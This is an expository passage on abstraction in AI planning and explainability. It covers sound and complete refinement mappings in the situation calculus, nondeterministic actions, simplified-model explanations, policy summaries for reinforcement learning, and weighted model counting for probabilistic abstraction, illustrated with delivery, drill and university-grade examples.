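A complete theory that isn't sound can get even the laws of the domain wrong. The following drill example is adapted from one that Banihashemi and colleagues give in letters. At the low level, pressing a button starts the motor if the drill is plugged in, and drilling requires a running motor. The initial facts leave open whether the drill is plugged in. In the high-level theory, the drill starts unplugged, and the axioms imply that pressing the button never starts the motor and that drilling is never possible.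 The theory's only scenario matches the low-level scenario in which the drill is unplugged, so the theory is complete. But anyone who concludes from it that the drill is harmless will be wrong if the drill is plugged in.

When the low-level theory is uncertain, soundness guarantees that a plan has a suitable run in each low-level scenario, but the run may differ between scenarios. For example, the theory might imply that exactly one of two parallel roads is closed but leave open which one. The driver can then certainly take the route, but no fixed list of roads works in both cases, so the driver has to look at the roads. If the theory settled every fact, there would be only one scenario and a fixed list would be enough. In 2018 the same researchers extended the framework to agents that learn facts as they act. They showed that soundness still holds if the agent learns at least as much at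 the low level as at the high level whenever it carries out a high-level action.

### A route that the low level rules out

The high-level delivery theory implies that the driver can take Route A, then Route C, and then deliver the shipment. Since the theory is sound, some sequence of low-level actions must achieve this. One such sequence has six actions: take road *a* to L1, road *b* to L2, road *f* to L4 and road *g* to the café, then unload and get a signature.

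The high-level theory is not complete, because it doesn't specify whether shipment 123 has priority. In high-level scenarios where it lacks priority, the driver can take Route A and then Route B. But the low-level theory includes the fact that 123 is an express shipment, so the translation of Priority is true and the driver can't take any road to L3. So no low-level scenario matches a high-level scenario in which the shipment lacks priority.

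This affects a dispatcher who wants to know where the truck might go, because the high-level theory allows the truck to take Route B but the low-level theory rules this out. It does not affect the plan through Route C, which is open to every shipment. A planner looking for a guarantee would not choose Route B anyway, since the high-level theory doesn't imply that it is available.

Adding the fact that shipment 123 has priority removes those scenarios. However, the high-level theory lists three route connections without ruling out others, so in some of its scenarios Route C also leads straight from the warehouse to the café. Adding the full route map as well makes the theory sound and complete.

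### Refining a plan one action at a time

Soundness has a second benefit for planning. High-level actions are deterministic, so a sequence of them leads to exactly one high-level situation. Condition 3 pairs every complete run of the translated sequence with that situation. Therefore, all these runs agree on every high-level fluent, and if the program for the next high-level action can be completed after one of them, it can be completed after all of them.

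A planner can therefore refine the actions one at a time, in order, choosing any refinement that works, and never has to change an earlier choice. If a plan has ten actions and each can be carried out in three ways, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, but the planner checks at most 30 options.

The planner may still have to search within a single high-level action. If it picks a road to L4 and every road onward is closed, that run of the program never finishes, and the guarantee covers only complete runs. Runs may also differ in ways that the high-level vocabulary omits, such as cost, so a planner that takes the first refinement it finds for each action may end up with an expensive trip.

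Such hidden differences are harmless only if they have no effect on later high-level actions. Suppose the low-level theory also tracks fuel, and Route A has a short version and a long one that leaves the truck with too little fuel for Route C. Route C is then possible after some runs of the Route A program but not others, so no high-level theory with this mapping can be sound. Adding a fluent for "enough fuel" doesn't fix this alone, because one deterministic action can't both preserve the fluent and make it false. When runs of one action lead to different high-level states, Banihashemi and colleagues suggest either choosing more abstract fluents that hide the difference or splitting the action in two. Here the difference affects whether the truck can take Route C, so the modeller should split Route A into a short route and a long one.

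### Three checks for soundness

Comparing all the scenarios of two theories directly is usually impractical, and there may be infinitely many. Banihashemi and colleagues proved that a high-level theory is sound exactly when the low-level theory passes three checks:

- **Initial facts.** The low-level initial facts imply the translation of every high-level initial fact.
- **Preconditions.** The translated precondition of each high-level action is true exactly when the action's program has a complete run.
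- **Effects.** After any complete run of an action's program, each translated fluent has the truth value that the high-level successor state axiom predicts, given the situation before the run.

The last two have to hold in every situation the agent can reach by running programs for high-level actions, but they don't have to hold in the middle of a program.

To show that passing the checks is enough, the proof constructs a high-level scenario from an arbitrary low-level one. After each sequence of high-level actions, a fluent is true in the new scenario if its translation is true after the corresponding low-level run. The three checks ensure, in order, that the high-level initial facts, precondition axioms and successor state axioms are true in the new scenario. It therefore satisfies the high-level theory and matches the low-level scenario.

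The delivery theory passes. The low-level facts include shipment 123's location (the warehouse), its destination (the café) and the three route connections. The program for "deliver" can finish exactly when the shipment is at its destination, because unloading requires this and makes it possible to get a signature. Route B goes through L3, which the driver can reach only if the weather is good and the shipment is not express, and this condition is the translation of "not Priority". Only road *e* is closed, no action opens or closes roads, and every route has a way around the closure. The programs also have the required effects, since unloading and signing make the translation of Delivered true, and driving the two roads of each route brings the shipment to the end of that route.

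Small changes would make the theory fail. If the high-level precondition for Route B omitted priority, it would be true for an express shipment even though the corresponding program could not run, so the second check would fail. If the program for "deliver" only unloaded the shipment, an unsigned shipment would be delivered according to the high-level axiom but not according to the translation, so the third check would fail.

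Once a high-level theory is known to be sound, its preconditions and effects already match, so checking completeness only requires checking that every high-level initial state has a low-level initial state that agrees with it on the translated fluents. This condition holds whenever the high-level initial facts determine the initial truth value of every high-level fluent and the low-level theory is consistent, so in that case a sound theory is also complete.

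If both theories describe finitely many objects, a computer can always decide whether the abstraction is sound. With infinitely many objects, this is still possible for some classes of theory, but in general the known methods may not reach an answer. Someone must first supply the high-level theory and the mapping. In *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions*, Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli construct the theory from an engineer's specifications. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) explores whether language models can help.

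### When the environment chooses the outcome

In the basic framework, the agent makes every choice in a program, but an agent doesn't choose whether to get a flat tyre. If the program for a trip were "drive, and either get a flat tyre or don't", a planner would pick the run without the flat. And if the high-level theory has a fluent for flat tyres, the two runs give it different values, so the abstraction can't be sound.

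De Giacomo and Lespérance (2021), in *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*, divide each action into the agent's part and the environment's reaction. For example, the agent chooses to drive from one place to another, and the environment determines whether a tyre goes flat. Together, the two parts form a complete action with only one possible result, so successor state axioms still work. Whether the agent can act must not depend on the reaction, and whenever the agent can act, at least one reaction must be possible.

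*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) extends refinement mappings to nondeterministic actions. Each high-level action now has two programs, one containing only the agent's choices and another that also specifies which high-level reaction each run counts as. The two programs must be able to end in exactly the same situations. The definition of bisimulation and the three checks stay the same, except that they apply to complete actions, including the reaction.

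In their example, a driver wants to get from location 11 to location 13, and any drive may cause a flat tyre. Of the six locations, 21, 22 and 31 have spare tyres, and 11, 12 and 13 don't. At the low level, driving and fixing a tyre are separate actions. The high level combines them into "drive and try to fix", which has three possible reactions: no flat, a flat that the driver fixes on arrival, and a flat that the driver can't fix because there is no spare. The high-level theory is sound and complete.

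The shortest plan goes from 11 to 12 and then to 13. It is a weak plan, which means that it works if the environment cooperates. A flat tyre on the way to 12 would strand the driver there. A strong plan reaches the goal however the environment reacts. Here the driver can go from 11 to 21, then to 31, 22 and 13. Every stop before the last has a spare, and a flat on arrival at 13 doesn't matter because the driver is already there. (The strategy printed in the paper allows the driver to go only to places with a spare, so a driver who followed it literally would wait at 22 for ever. An exception for the destination fixes this.)

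Reactions can also represent outside events, such as road closures. In a second example, a high-level route is closed if road *k* is closed or if the parallel roads *c* and *d* are both closed. When road *d* closes, the route closes only if *c* was closed already. The high-level action "check route status" has to report changes, so its program first records which roads are already closed. Someone designing a mapping can easily miss the need to store extra information at the low level.

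### What a high-level strategy guarantees

When two scenarios match, replacing each action in a weak plan for the high-level goal with its program gives a weak plan for the translated goal. The same holds for strong plans only under an additional condition, because matching covers only complete runs.

For example, suppose the program for "cross the river" is to drive to the dock and board the ferry, but the ferry may never come. Every complete run ends on the far bank, so the high-level theory can have "across" as the only outcome and still be sound. Crossing the river is therefore a strong plan at the high level, even though the driver may be stuck at the dock.

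The extra condition is that whenever the program for a high-level action can be completed, the agent has a strategy for completing it regardless of how the environment reacts. The agent only has to make sure that the program ends, not control its outcome. Banihashemi and colleagues proved that under this condition, every strong high-level plan has a refinement that is a strong low-level plan. A stricter condition requires every run of the program to end, so the agent needs no strategy to complete it. The program for "drive and try to fix" also meets the stricter condition, since it consists of one drive and at most one repair.

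The same guarantee holds for tasks written as programs, such as going to 31 and then to 13, as long as no parts of the high-level program run concurrently. *Situation Calculus Temporally Lifted Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli, 2025) proves a similar result for goals written in temporal logic.

The guarantee holds only from the high level to the low level. For example, a driver may be able to choose between a paved road that never causes flats and a gravel road that sometimes does. If the high-level theory combines them into one action, the environment appears to determine whether a tyre goes flat, and there may be no strong high-level plan, even though the driver can take the paved road at the low level. An optional condition in the framework rules out such cases by requiring that the environment can bring about each high-level reaction by itself.

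A strong plan has to work no matter how the environment responds. If a robot's gripper sometimes slips, "try again until it holds" is not a strong plan, because the gripper could slip every time. Banihashemi and colleagues leave for future work plans that assume a fairer environment. Their theories also have no probabilities, so they represent a gripper that slips once in a thousand attempts the same way as one that almost always slips.

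## Turning a record of behaviour into an explanation

A planner uses a refinement mapping to turn high-level actions into low-level ones. Explaining what a robot or a driver did requires going the other way, from a record of low-level actions to the high-level actions behind them. The mapping may allow more than one answer. Suppose an agent can carry out action A by doing C or D, and action B by doing D or E. If the record shows D, the agent may have done A or B, and we couldn't tell which even if we knew every other fact about the world.

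Banihashemi and colleagues give this example and accept both A and B as possible descriptions of what happened. They also work out when only one description is possible, because a client who asks what happened to a parcel usually expects a single answer.

### From roads back to routes

A record has at most one translation into complete high-level actions if the mapping meets three conditions:

1. A complete run of one high-level action's program is never also a run of another's, not even an unfinished one.
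2. A complete run of a program can't be extended into a longer run of the same program.
3. Every complete run contains at least one low-level action.

The first condition rules out the example with A and B. It also has to cover unfinished runs. For example, if "drop off" meant unloading, "get a receipt" meant getting a signature, and "deliver" meant doing both in that order, then a record of unloading and signing could be read as one delivery or two smaller actions. The second condition fails if "drive" means taking one or more roads, because taking two roads could be read as one drive or two. Without the third condition, an action with an empty program could appear anywhere in the translation, any number of times.

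A record may also stop partway through a high-level action, so the translation uses the largest prefix, which is the longest opening part of the record made up entirely of complete high-level actions. Every record has exactly one largest prefix, because an empty opening part counts as a sequence of no actions, and different opening parts of a record have different lengths.

In the delivery example, Route A runs from the warehouse through L1 to L2, and Route C runs from L2 through L4 to the café. Suppose the driver takes road *a* to L1, road *b* to L2 and then road *f* to L4.

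| Record so far | Largest prefix | Translation | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | empty | no completed action | *a*, the start of Route A |
| *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | Route A | nothing |
| *a*, *b*, *f* | *a*, *b* | Route A | *f*, the start of Route C |

After the second road, a manager can use the high-level theory to answer questions without looking at the roads again. The theory implies that the shipment is now at L2 and that "deliver" can't be the next action, because the shipment isn't at the café. Since the theory is sound, both conclusions are true of the real truck. Answers about what might come next are less reliable because the theory isn't complete. It still allows Route B, which this express shipment can't take.

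The three conditions don't ensure that the translation covers the whole record, because the agent might do something that isn't part of any high-level action. Banihashemi and colleagues add a fourth condition, that every possible low-level run is the beginning of some sequence of high-level actions. Any part of the record left untranslated is then an unfinished high-level action.

This is a strong condition, and the delivery theory doesn't meet it. The theory requires only that the shipment be off the truck before the driver gets a signature, so the driver could get a second signature after delivering. Because no high-level action starts with a signature, the largest prefix would end just before the second one and never grow again, whatever the driver did next. Banihashemi and colleagues mention a weaker condition that covers only the runs of a program describing how the agent behaves. If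 that program includes only one signature per delivery, this problem doesn't arise.

The translation is unique only within one low-level scenario. For example, handing over a parcel might count as "deliver" if the address is the customer's and as "leave with a neighbour" if it isn't. If the low-level theory leaves open whose address it is, the same handover translates to "deliver" in some scenarios and "leave with a neighbour" in the others. An observer then has to keep track of every possible translation or add restrictions that leave only one. Banihashemi and colleagues left this problem to future work.

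### Why the agent did not do something else

A translated record describes what the agent did, but people who ask for an explanation often want to know why it didn't do what they expected. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) answers such questions by looking for the simplest model in which the expected alternative visibly fails.

In one example, someone asks a robot chef to bake a cake, and the robot replies that it can't. Its planner has searched a detailed model of arm movements and possible slips and found no plan. The person is unlikely to want to read that whole search. Even if the arm could reach everywhere and never slipped, the task would be impossible, because mixing batter requires a whisk and there isn't one. A model with little more than the mixing action is therefore enough to explain the failure. The robot can also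 show a sample attempt that fails at the mixing step.

The method first turns the question into a limit on what any policy (a rule for choosing actions) can achieve. The limit takes one of three forms: no policy has a cost below a given amount, no policy can reach the goal, or no policy reaches it with more than a given probability. The explanation consists of the limit, a simplified model in which it holds, and usually a sample run that illustrates it.

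A simplification is acceptable if every limit that holds in the simplified model also holds in the original. The four kinds that Sreedharan and colleagues use meet this condition because they are optimistic. They never raise the lowest possible cost or reduce the best chance of success, so if the alternative fails in the simplified model, it also fails in the original.

- **Dropping fluents.** Suppose mixing produces smooth batter half the time, batter with bubbles a quarter of the time, and no batter otherwise. If the model ignores bubbles, mixing produces batter three quarters of the time.
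- **Removing chance.** Each possible outcome of an action becomes a separate action, so the agent can choose the outcome it wants.
- **Setting an easier goal.** If every way of baking a cake involves making batter, and the robot can't make batter, it can't bake a cake.
- **Removing irrelevant parts.** The model can omit an industrial mixer if the robot can use it only in a factory and can never get to one.

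Like an over-approximation, the simplified model can be trusted when it rules something out, but not when it shows that the agent can do something. For example, removing chance lets the agent choose whether mixing succeeds. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore require the system to tell the user that the model is a simplification.

### Searching for the simplest model

The ideal search would minimize the effort a person needs to see that the limit holds. No one knows how to calculate that effort, so the researchers use stand-ins, such as the time a planning program takes to solve the model. Their basic search tries every combination of simplifications and keeps the one that scores lowest on the chosen stand-in. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of simplifications, and testing each combination requires solving a planning problem.

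A faster version, stratified search, selects fluents first, because removing a yes-or-no fluent halves the number of states. It starts with only the fluents in the goal and adds others until the limit holds. Among the models with the fewest fluents, it picks the one with the lowest score. It then tries removing chance, setting an easier goal and removing irrelevant parts, in that order, and keeps each change only if the limit still holds. Irrelevant parts come last because an easier goal can make more of the model irrelevant.

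Applying a simplification takes little computation. Dropping fluents and removing unreachable actions take time polynomial in the size of the model's description, and removing chance takes one pass through the description. Changing the goal takes constant time once the program has a suitable intermediate goal. Finding all such goals is PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known, but a program can find some of them in polynomial time. Testing candidate models takes the most computation because it still requires solving planning problems.

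Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on 63 problems from seven planning domains. The simplified description was smaller in every domain, and planning programs solved the simplified problems faster in all but one. In a domain about elevators, the average size fell from 75 to 8 and the solving time from 58 seconds to 1, and the search took 10 seconds. In Zenotravel, a domain about air travel, the solving time fell from 534 seconds to 1, but finding the simplification took 11,357 seconds (more than three hours), which is too long for a user waiting for an answer.

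### What the simpler models did for readers

Planning programs are only a stand-in for people, so the researchers also tested 180 participants in six groups. Everyone read a dialogue in which a system estimates the travel time to an airport, the user asks why the trip can't take less than an hour, and the system answers with a description of the model and one sample run. One group got all four simplifications, four groups got three of them, and the last group got the full model. Participants then chose ways to speed up the trip from five options, two of which were correct. In each group, the two fastest participants with all the right answers earned a bonus.

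| Model in the explanation | Characters | Chose a correct option | Average time if correct | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 22 of 27 | 238 s | 85% |
| Chance left in | 1,805 | 23 of 27 | 281 s | 81% |
| Irrelevant parts left in | 2,274 | 24 of 27 | 370 s | 81% |
| Original goal | 2,429 | 17 of 24 | 249 s | 67% |
| All fluents kept | 3,211 | 20 of 24 | 300 s | 67% |
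| Full model | 4,596 | 18 of 21 | 394 s | 90% |

People who read the simplified model reached a correct answer in about four minutes, compared with six and a half for the full model, a difference far too large to put down to chance. They were not clearly more accurate. Sreedharan and colleagues point to their higher number of correct answers, 22 against 18, but the share was slightly lower, 81% against 86%. Those percentages leave out people who ran out of time or failed a check that they had read the instructions, and more of them were in the full-model group. When all 30 people in each group are counted, 73% of the simplified-model group answered correctly, against 60% of the full-model group, but with groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

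Results from the groups in between suggest that length isn't the main problem for readers. Leaving in irrelevant actions slowed people down more than keeping all the fluents did, even though the text with irrelevant actions was almost a third shorter. Keeping the original goal hardly slowed people down, but only 71% answered correctly, perhaps because they had to follow a longer chain of steps.

### Summaries of learned policies

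The methods described so far require a hand-written model of the agent's actions. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, often has no such model. It has a policy, typically a neural network that selects an action in each state, and a record of the states it has passed through. A policy summary is meant to turn these into a small graph that a person can read.

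*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced abstract policy graphs to explain an agent's behaviour from a record of it. Each node is a group of states in which the agent behaves similarly, and each arrow shows the probability of moving from one group to another. The algorithm first groups states by the action the agent takes. It then finds the yes-or-no feature that makes the largest difference to the expected future reward within a group, splits the group on that feature, and repeats until no feature makes much difference. The probability on each arrow is the share of recorded steps from the first group that lead to the second.

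The procedure resembles partition refinement, but it splits groups by expected reward instead of by where their states can lead. It does this because the agent probably treats states of similar value alike, though it may not, since quite different courses of action can have the same expected reward. The graph also relies on the assumption that the current group is enough to predict the next one, as the faulty 1/3 model of the bell did.

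Topin and Veloso measured the resulting error in a simulated workshop, where the agent has to make items that require other items. A workshop with 15 items has 32,768 states. When actions had fixed results, the graphs predicted the agent's later actions consistently well. When chance determined whether making an item used up its ingredients, accuracy declined steadily as the predictions reached further ahead. The graphs grew more slowly than the number of items and stayed small even in workshops with over a billion states. A study with users was still running when the paper was published, so the paper shows how well the graphs match the policy but not whether they help people understand it better.

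Graphs of this kind become unwieldy when several agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) used a later version of the method to build one graph per agent for teams of four to nine simulated robots. Each team's graphs had between 265 and 1,274 nodes in total. The paper's own method summarises a run in a single diagram of tasks, with arrows from each task to those that came after it, and these diagrams had no more than 20 nodes. They are smaller partly because each describes one run, while the graphs cover a hundred.

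Boggess and colleagues proved that their diagram includes every task an agent did and never reverses their order. The proof covers only the run used to make the diagram. In a search-and-rescue setting with nine robots, a hundred runs produced a hundred different diagrams, so an accurate diagram of one run can differ greatly from what the team does in the next. In their user study, they therefore showed people the three most common plans and how often each occurred. The 20 participants answered, on average, 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with this summary and 3.1 with the older graphs.

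### Faithful to the agent, useful to a person

Showing that an abstraction is faithful, meaning that it matches the system it describes, requires different evidence from showing that the explanation helps someone. A researcher can establish faithfulness without users, either by a proof when there are models at both levels or by comparing the abstraction's predictions with recorded behaviour when there is only a trained policy. Testing whether the explanation helps requires people, a task, and a comparison group that does the task with a different explanation or none.

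An explanation can be faithful to the record but give an operator little to act on. Boggess and colleagues also generate answers to questions such as "When do these robots do this task?", and mark conditions as "may be needed" if the record doesn't show the order of events. In a simulated warehouse with 19 tasks, the robots' timing was so loosely connected that the method found 153 conditions that may be needed and none that must be.

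*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) tested faithfulness and usefulness separately. Its method draws graphs of which quantities in a game influence which others. To test faithfulness, the researchers used the graphs to predict a trained agent's actions in four environments, and were right 86% to 91% of the time. A simple decision tree did better in the easiest environment and worse in the other three. To test usefulness, they asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers were correct with the graphs, compared with four of eight when players could look back at earlier states and see scores for how much each feature mattered.

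The second result is only suggestive because the test had eight people, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The accuracy figures also don't show that the players' graphs were faithful, because the accuracy test used different graphs. The graphs in that test included the agent's action, while the players' graphs related numbers of units, such as barracks and workers. Zhang and colleagues call a graph faithful if it matches how the policy behaves in recorded games, even if it doesn't match the computation inside the network. Two networks that play identically would therefore get the same graph even if they compute their moves differently.

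*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* tests how the two properties interact. In this 2025 study, 29 participants predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. They also say whether they think the explanation contains hallucinations, which are statements a language model has made up. The researchers can then compare the effects of suspected and actual hallucinations.

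Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier than setting them a task, but their answers are weak evidence for either claim. In the airport study, readers were most satisfied with the full model, which took them the longest. In the study of robot teams, participants did clearly better with the new summary but rated it higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports some methods that improved both faithfulness and people's ratings, but concludes that plausibility and the usual measures of faithfulness need not improve together.

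Automatic scores can't replace people's judgments either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared people's ratings with automatic scores for explanations that describe what would have had to be different for a model to give another output. The scores were only weakly related to the ratings, and combining several scores did not reliably improve the match.

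## Abstracting a probabilistic model that does not change over time

A refinement mapping can also connect two models that contain probabilities but no actions, such as models of which symptoms go with which diseases, or of how grades depend on the difficulty of a course. These models describe a single moment, so the high-level model only has to give the right probabilities for that moment. Belle adapted the definitions of Banihashemi and colleagues to this case.

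### Merging courses and grades

Belle's main example is a university database. A course is easy with probability 0.7, medium with probability 0.1 and hard with probability 0.2. A student with a low IQ gets a 7, 8, 9 or 10 in an easy course and a 5, 6, 7 or 8 in any other course, with all four grades equally likely. The high-level model has fewer kinds of course and fewer grades:

| High-level term | Low-level translation |
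|---|---|
| easy | easy |
| not easy | medium or hard |
| bad | 5 or 6 |
| ok | 7 or 8 |
| good | 9 or 10 |

At the high level, a course is easy with probability 0.7. In an easy course, the student is equally likely to get an ok grade or a good one, and in any other course, a bad grade or an ok one. If nobody knows how difficult the course is, the two models give the same probabilities:

| Grade | Low level | High level |
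|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.3 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| ok | 0.7 × (0.25 + 0.25) + 0.3 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| good | 0.7 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |

They also agree on combinations. For example, the probability that the course is easy and the grade is ok is 0.35 in both.

### The push-forward distribution

A refinement mapping determines an abstraction map, because each low-level state settles which high-level terms are true. A medium course with a grade of 7, for instance, becomes "not easy, ok". The push-forward distribution gives each high-level state the total probability of the low-level states mapped to it. If *h* is the abstraction map and *B* is any set of high-level states, then

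*P*_high(*B*) = *P*_low(*h*(*s*) is in *B*).

Every abstraction map has exactly one push-forward distribution, and a high-level model that uses it is an exact abstraction. A model of a single moment therefore can't fail the way the bell model did. If the counter is equally likely to be at 0, 1, 2 or 3, the model correctly gives the bell a 1/4 probability of ringing. The bell model went wrong when it used such averages to predict the next step.

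However, calculating the push-forward distribution can take as much work as answering questions with the low-level model. The result may also depend on details that the high-level model leaves out. Suppose we change the example so that hard courses give only 5s and 6s. A third of the courses that are not easy are medium, and half the grades in those are ok, so the probability of an ok grade in a course that is not easy is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The high-level model with this number is exact. But if the university makes medium and hard courses equally common, the probability becomes 1/4. In the original example it is 1/2 for any mix, because medium and hard courses have the same grades.

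*An Algebraic Framework for Hierarchical Probabilistic Abstraction* (Upreti and Belle, 2025) stacks exact abstractions in layers, where each layer's distribution is the push-forward of the one below. For example, merging "ok" and "good" into "pass" gives a third layer in which the student passes with probability 0.85. The paper also defines a highest possible abstraction, beyond which a model would lose essential relationships. This limit depends on which questions we need to answer with the model, because preserving probabilities does not set a limit by itself: even a model with only one state, which has probability 1, is a push-forward.

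### Weighted model counting

Belle describes both levels with logical theories whose statements carry weights. An atom is a basic statement such as "the course is easy", and a literal is an atom or its negation. A scenario makes every atom true or false in a way that satisfies the theory. Its weight is the product of the weights of all the literals that are true in it. Weighted model counting adds up the weights of the scenarios:

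WMC(Δ, *w*) = Σ (over scenarios *M* of Δ) Π (over literals *l* true in *M*) *w*(*l*),

where Δ is the theory and *w* gives the weights. To find the probability of a statement φ given some evidence *e*, we divide the total weight of the scenarios in which both are true by the total weight of those in which *e* is true.

For example, suppose a student gets a good grade exactly when the course is easy and a fair coin lands heads. "Easy" has weight 0.7 and "not easy" has weight 0.3. Heads and tails each have weight 0.5. The literals about the grade have weight 1 because the theory already determines the grade.

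| Course | Coin | Grade | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | heads | good | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| easy | tails | not good | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| not easy | heads | not good | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| not easy | tails | not good | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |

The weights add up to 1, and a good grade has probability 0.35. If we learn that the grade is not good, the probability that the course is easy falls from 0.7 to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54.

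An atom's weight is not always its probability. In Belle's printed encoding of the university example, the atoms "easy", "medium" and "hard" have weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, their negations have weights 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, and exactly one of the three atoms must be true. Scenarios with an easy course have weights proportional to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504, compared with 0.024 for medium and 0.054 for hard, so the probability of an easy course is about 0.87 instead of 0.7.

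One simple way to avoid the problem is to give the three negations a weight of 1. An encoding by Adnan Darwiche does this for the variables that carry probabilities, and *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) uses that encoding. Another is to make the choice in stages, as *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) shows. One atom determines whether the course is easy, with probability 0.7, and another determines whether a course that is not easy is medium, with probability 1/3.

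Belle chose weighted model counting partly because it separates the logic from the numbers, so one can compare two theories with or without their weights. One can also translate many kinds of probabilistic model into it. The calculation is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) relates these calculations to Markov chains, which move at random from state to state. In a Markov chain built from such a model, merging bisimilar states can remove variables irrelevant to the question.

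### From possibility to probability

With no actions to match, only the first of the three conditions that Banihashemi and colleagues use for agents remains: two scenarios match if each high-level atom is true exactly when its translation is. Soundness and completeness keep their earlier definitions, and Belle adds requirements about probability:

| Abstraction | Requirement | What it is meant to preserve |
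|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | the theories are sound, complete or both | what is possible and what is certain, ignoring the weights |
| Weighted sound | the theory is sound, and every literal that has a positive probability at the low level also has one at the high level | possibility from low to high, certainty from high to low |
| Weighted complete | the theory is complete, and every literal that has a positive probability at the high level also has one at the low level | possibility from high to low, certainty from low to high |
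| Weighted exact | the theories are sound and complete, and every formula has the same probability at both levels | probabilities and the logical match |
| Weak exact | every formula has the same probability at both levels | probabilities only |

The weighted definitions are needed because a weight of zero can rule out something that the theory allows. Suppose the high-level theory allows both ok and good grades in easy courses, but its weights make every grade in an easy course good. The model then gives an ok grade in an easy course a probability of 0. Half the grades in easy courses are ok, so the model is not a weighted sound abstraction.

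Checking the literals is enough to establish weighted soundness. Any low-level scenario with a positive weight has a matching high-level scenario. Each literal in the high-level scenario has a translation that is true in the low-level one, so the translation has a positive probability. By the definition, so does the literal, which means its weight can't be zero. The high-level scenario's weight is the product of its literals' weights, so it is also positive.

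Belle states a similar result for weighted completeness without proof, but it is false. Suppose a shop has two assistants, Ann and Ben. The low-level theory says that if both are away, the shop is closed. For each assistant, "present" and "away" have equal weights at both levels, but "the shop is closed" has a weight of zero at the low level. The high-level theory leaves out whether the shop is closed and places no restrictions on who is away. It is complete, because even the scenario in which both are away matches a low-level one, in which the shop is closed. The condition on literals also holds, since each assistant can be present or away with positive probability at both levels. Yet the probability that both are away is 1/4 in the high-level model and 0 in the low-level model. To guarantee the result, one has to check that every complete high-level scenario with positive probability also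 has positive probability at the low level.

### Equal probabilities, different theories

In a weak exact abstraction, the two models give every statement the same probability, but their theories can disagree about what is possible, as long as the weights give the disputed scenarios a probability of zero.

In one of Belle's examples, slightly adapted, the low-level theory is that computer science courses involve programming and physics courses involve fieldwork. The high-level theory merges the two subjects into "science" and implies that every science course involves both programming and fieldwork. This is unsound because the low-level theory allows a computer science course without fieldwork. If every course in the current catalogue happens to involve both, however, the low-level weights give a course without fieldwork a probability of zero, and suitable high-level weights make all the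 probabilities match.

If the university later adds a computer science course without fieldwork, the low-level modeller only has to change a weight, but the high-level modeller has to rewrite the theory, because no weights can give a positive probability to something the theory rules out. Belle therefore recommends checking that the two theories match logically when probabilities come from data and may change, or when people know only limits on them, such as "at least 0.4". If the theories match, a modeller can keep the high-level theory and update only its weights.

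### Learning a detail that the high level leaves out

People often ask questions in high-level terms when the evidence is low-level, for example when a system must use a sensor reading to answer a user's question. Suppose we learn that a course is medium and want to know the probability of an ok grade, but the high-level model has no term for "medium".

Belle's method weakens the evidence. It finds the high-level atoms whose translations contain the observed literal but not its negation, and joins these atoms with "or". Here the only such atom is "not easy", which translates to "medium or hard". In an exact abstraction, the high-level answer given "not easy" equals the low-level answer given "medium or hard", but it may differ from the low-level answer given "medium".

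In the original example the lost detail makes no difference, since the probability of an ok grade is 0.5 in both medium and hard courses. In the variant where hard courses give only a 5 or a 6, it matters:

| What we learn | Probability of an ok grade, low level | High-level answer |
|---|---|---|
| the course is medium | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| the course is hard | 0 | 1/6 |
| the course is medium or hard | 1/6 | 1/6 |

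The high-level answer is too low for a medium course and too high for a hard one, so it can't serve as a lower or upper bound for both. A modeller who expects this kind of evidence should keep medium and hard courses separate.

Belle also requires the observed fact to imply its weakened version. Suppose a modeller defined "not easy" as "medium or hard, and the student does not have a low IQ". Someone who learned only that the course was medium would then conclude that the student does not have a low IQ, which nobody had observed. This can't happen when the translation only joins literals with "or".

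### Guessing an abstraction and testing it

Belle's third question is how to find a high-level model, and he describes a guess-and-test search for one. Someone supplies the low-level theory and a high-level vocabulary. The program guesses a high-level theory, its weights and a refinement mapping, tests whether the result is a weak exact abstraction, and guesses again if it isn't. Since weights are real numbers, there are infinitely many possible guesses. Guessing only the mapping and calculating the push-forward distribution is more practical, though the high-level vocabulary may be too small to express that distribution as a theory with weights.

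The test requires every formula to have the same probability at both levels, and ten atoms can form 2¹⁰²⁴ formulas with different meanings. The probability of a formula is the sum of the probabilities of the scenarios in which it is true, so we only need to compare the probabilities of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of making ten atoms true or false.

Belle proposes a much shorter test that compares only the 20 literals. It assumes that the mapping is separable, meaning that high-level formulas with no atoms in common have translations with no atoms in common. Belle's theorem is that, under this assumption, if every literal has the same probability at both levels, then so does every formula.

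A counterexample needs only two atoms at each level. Suppose *p* and *q* are equivalent in the high-level theory, while the low-level atoms *a* and *b* are independent. The mapping translates *p* as *a* and *q* as *b*, so it is separable.
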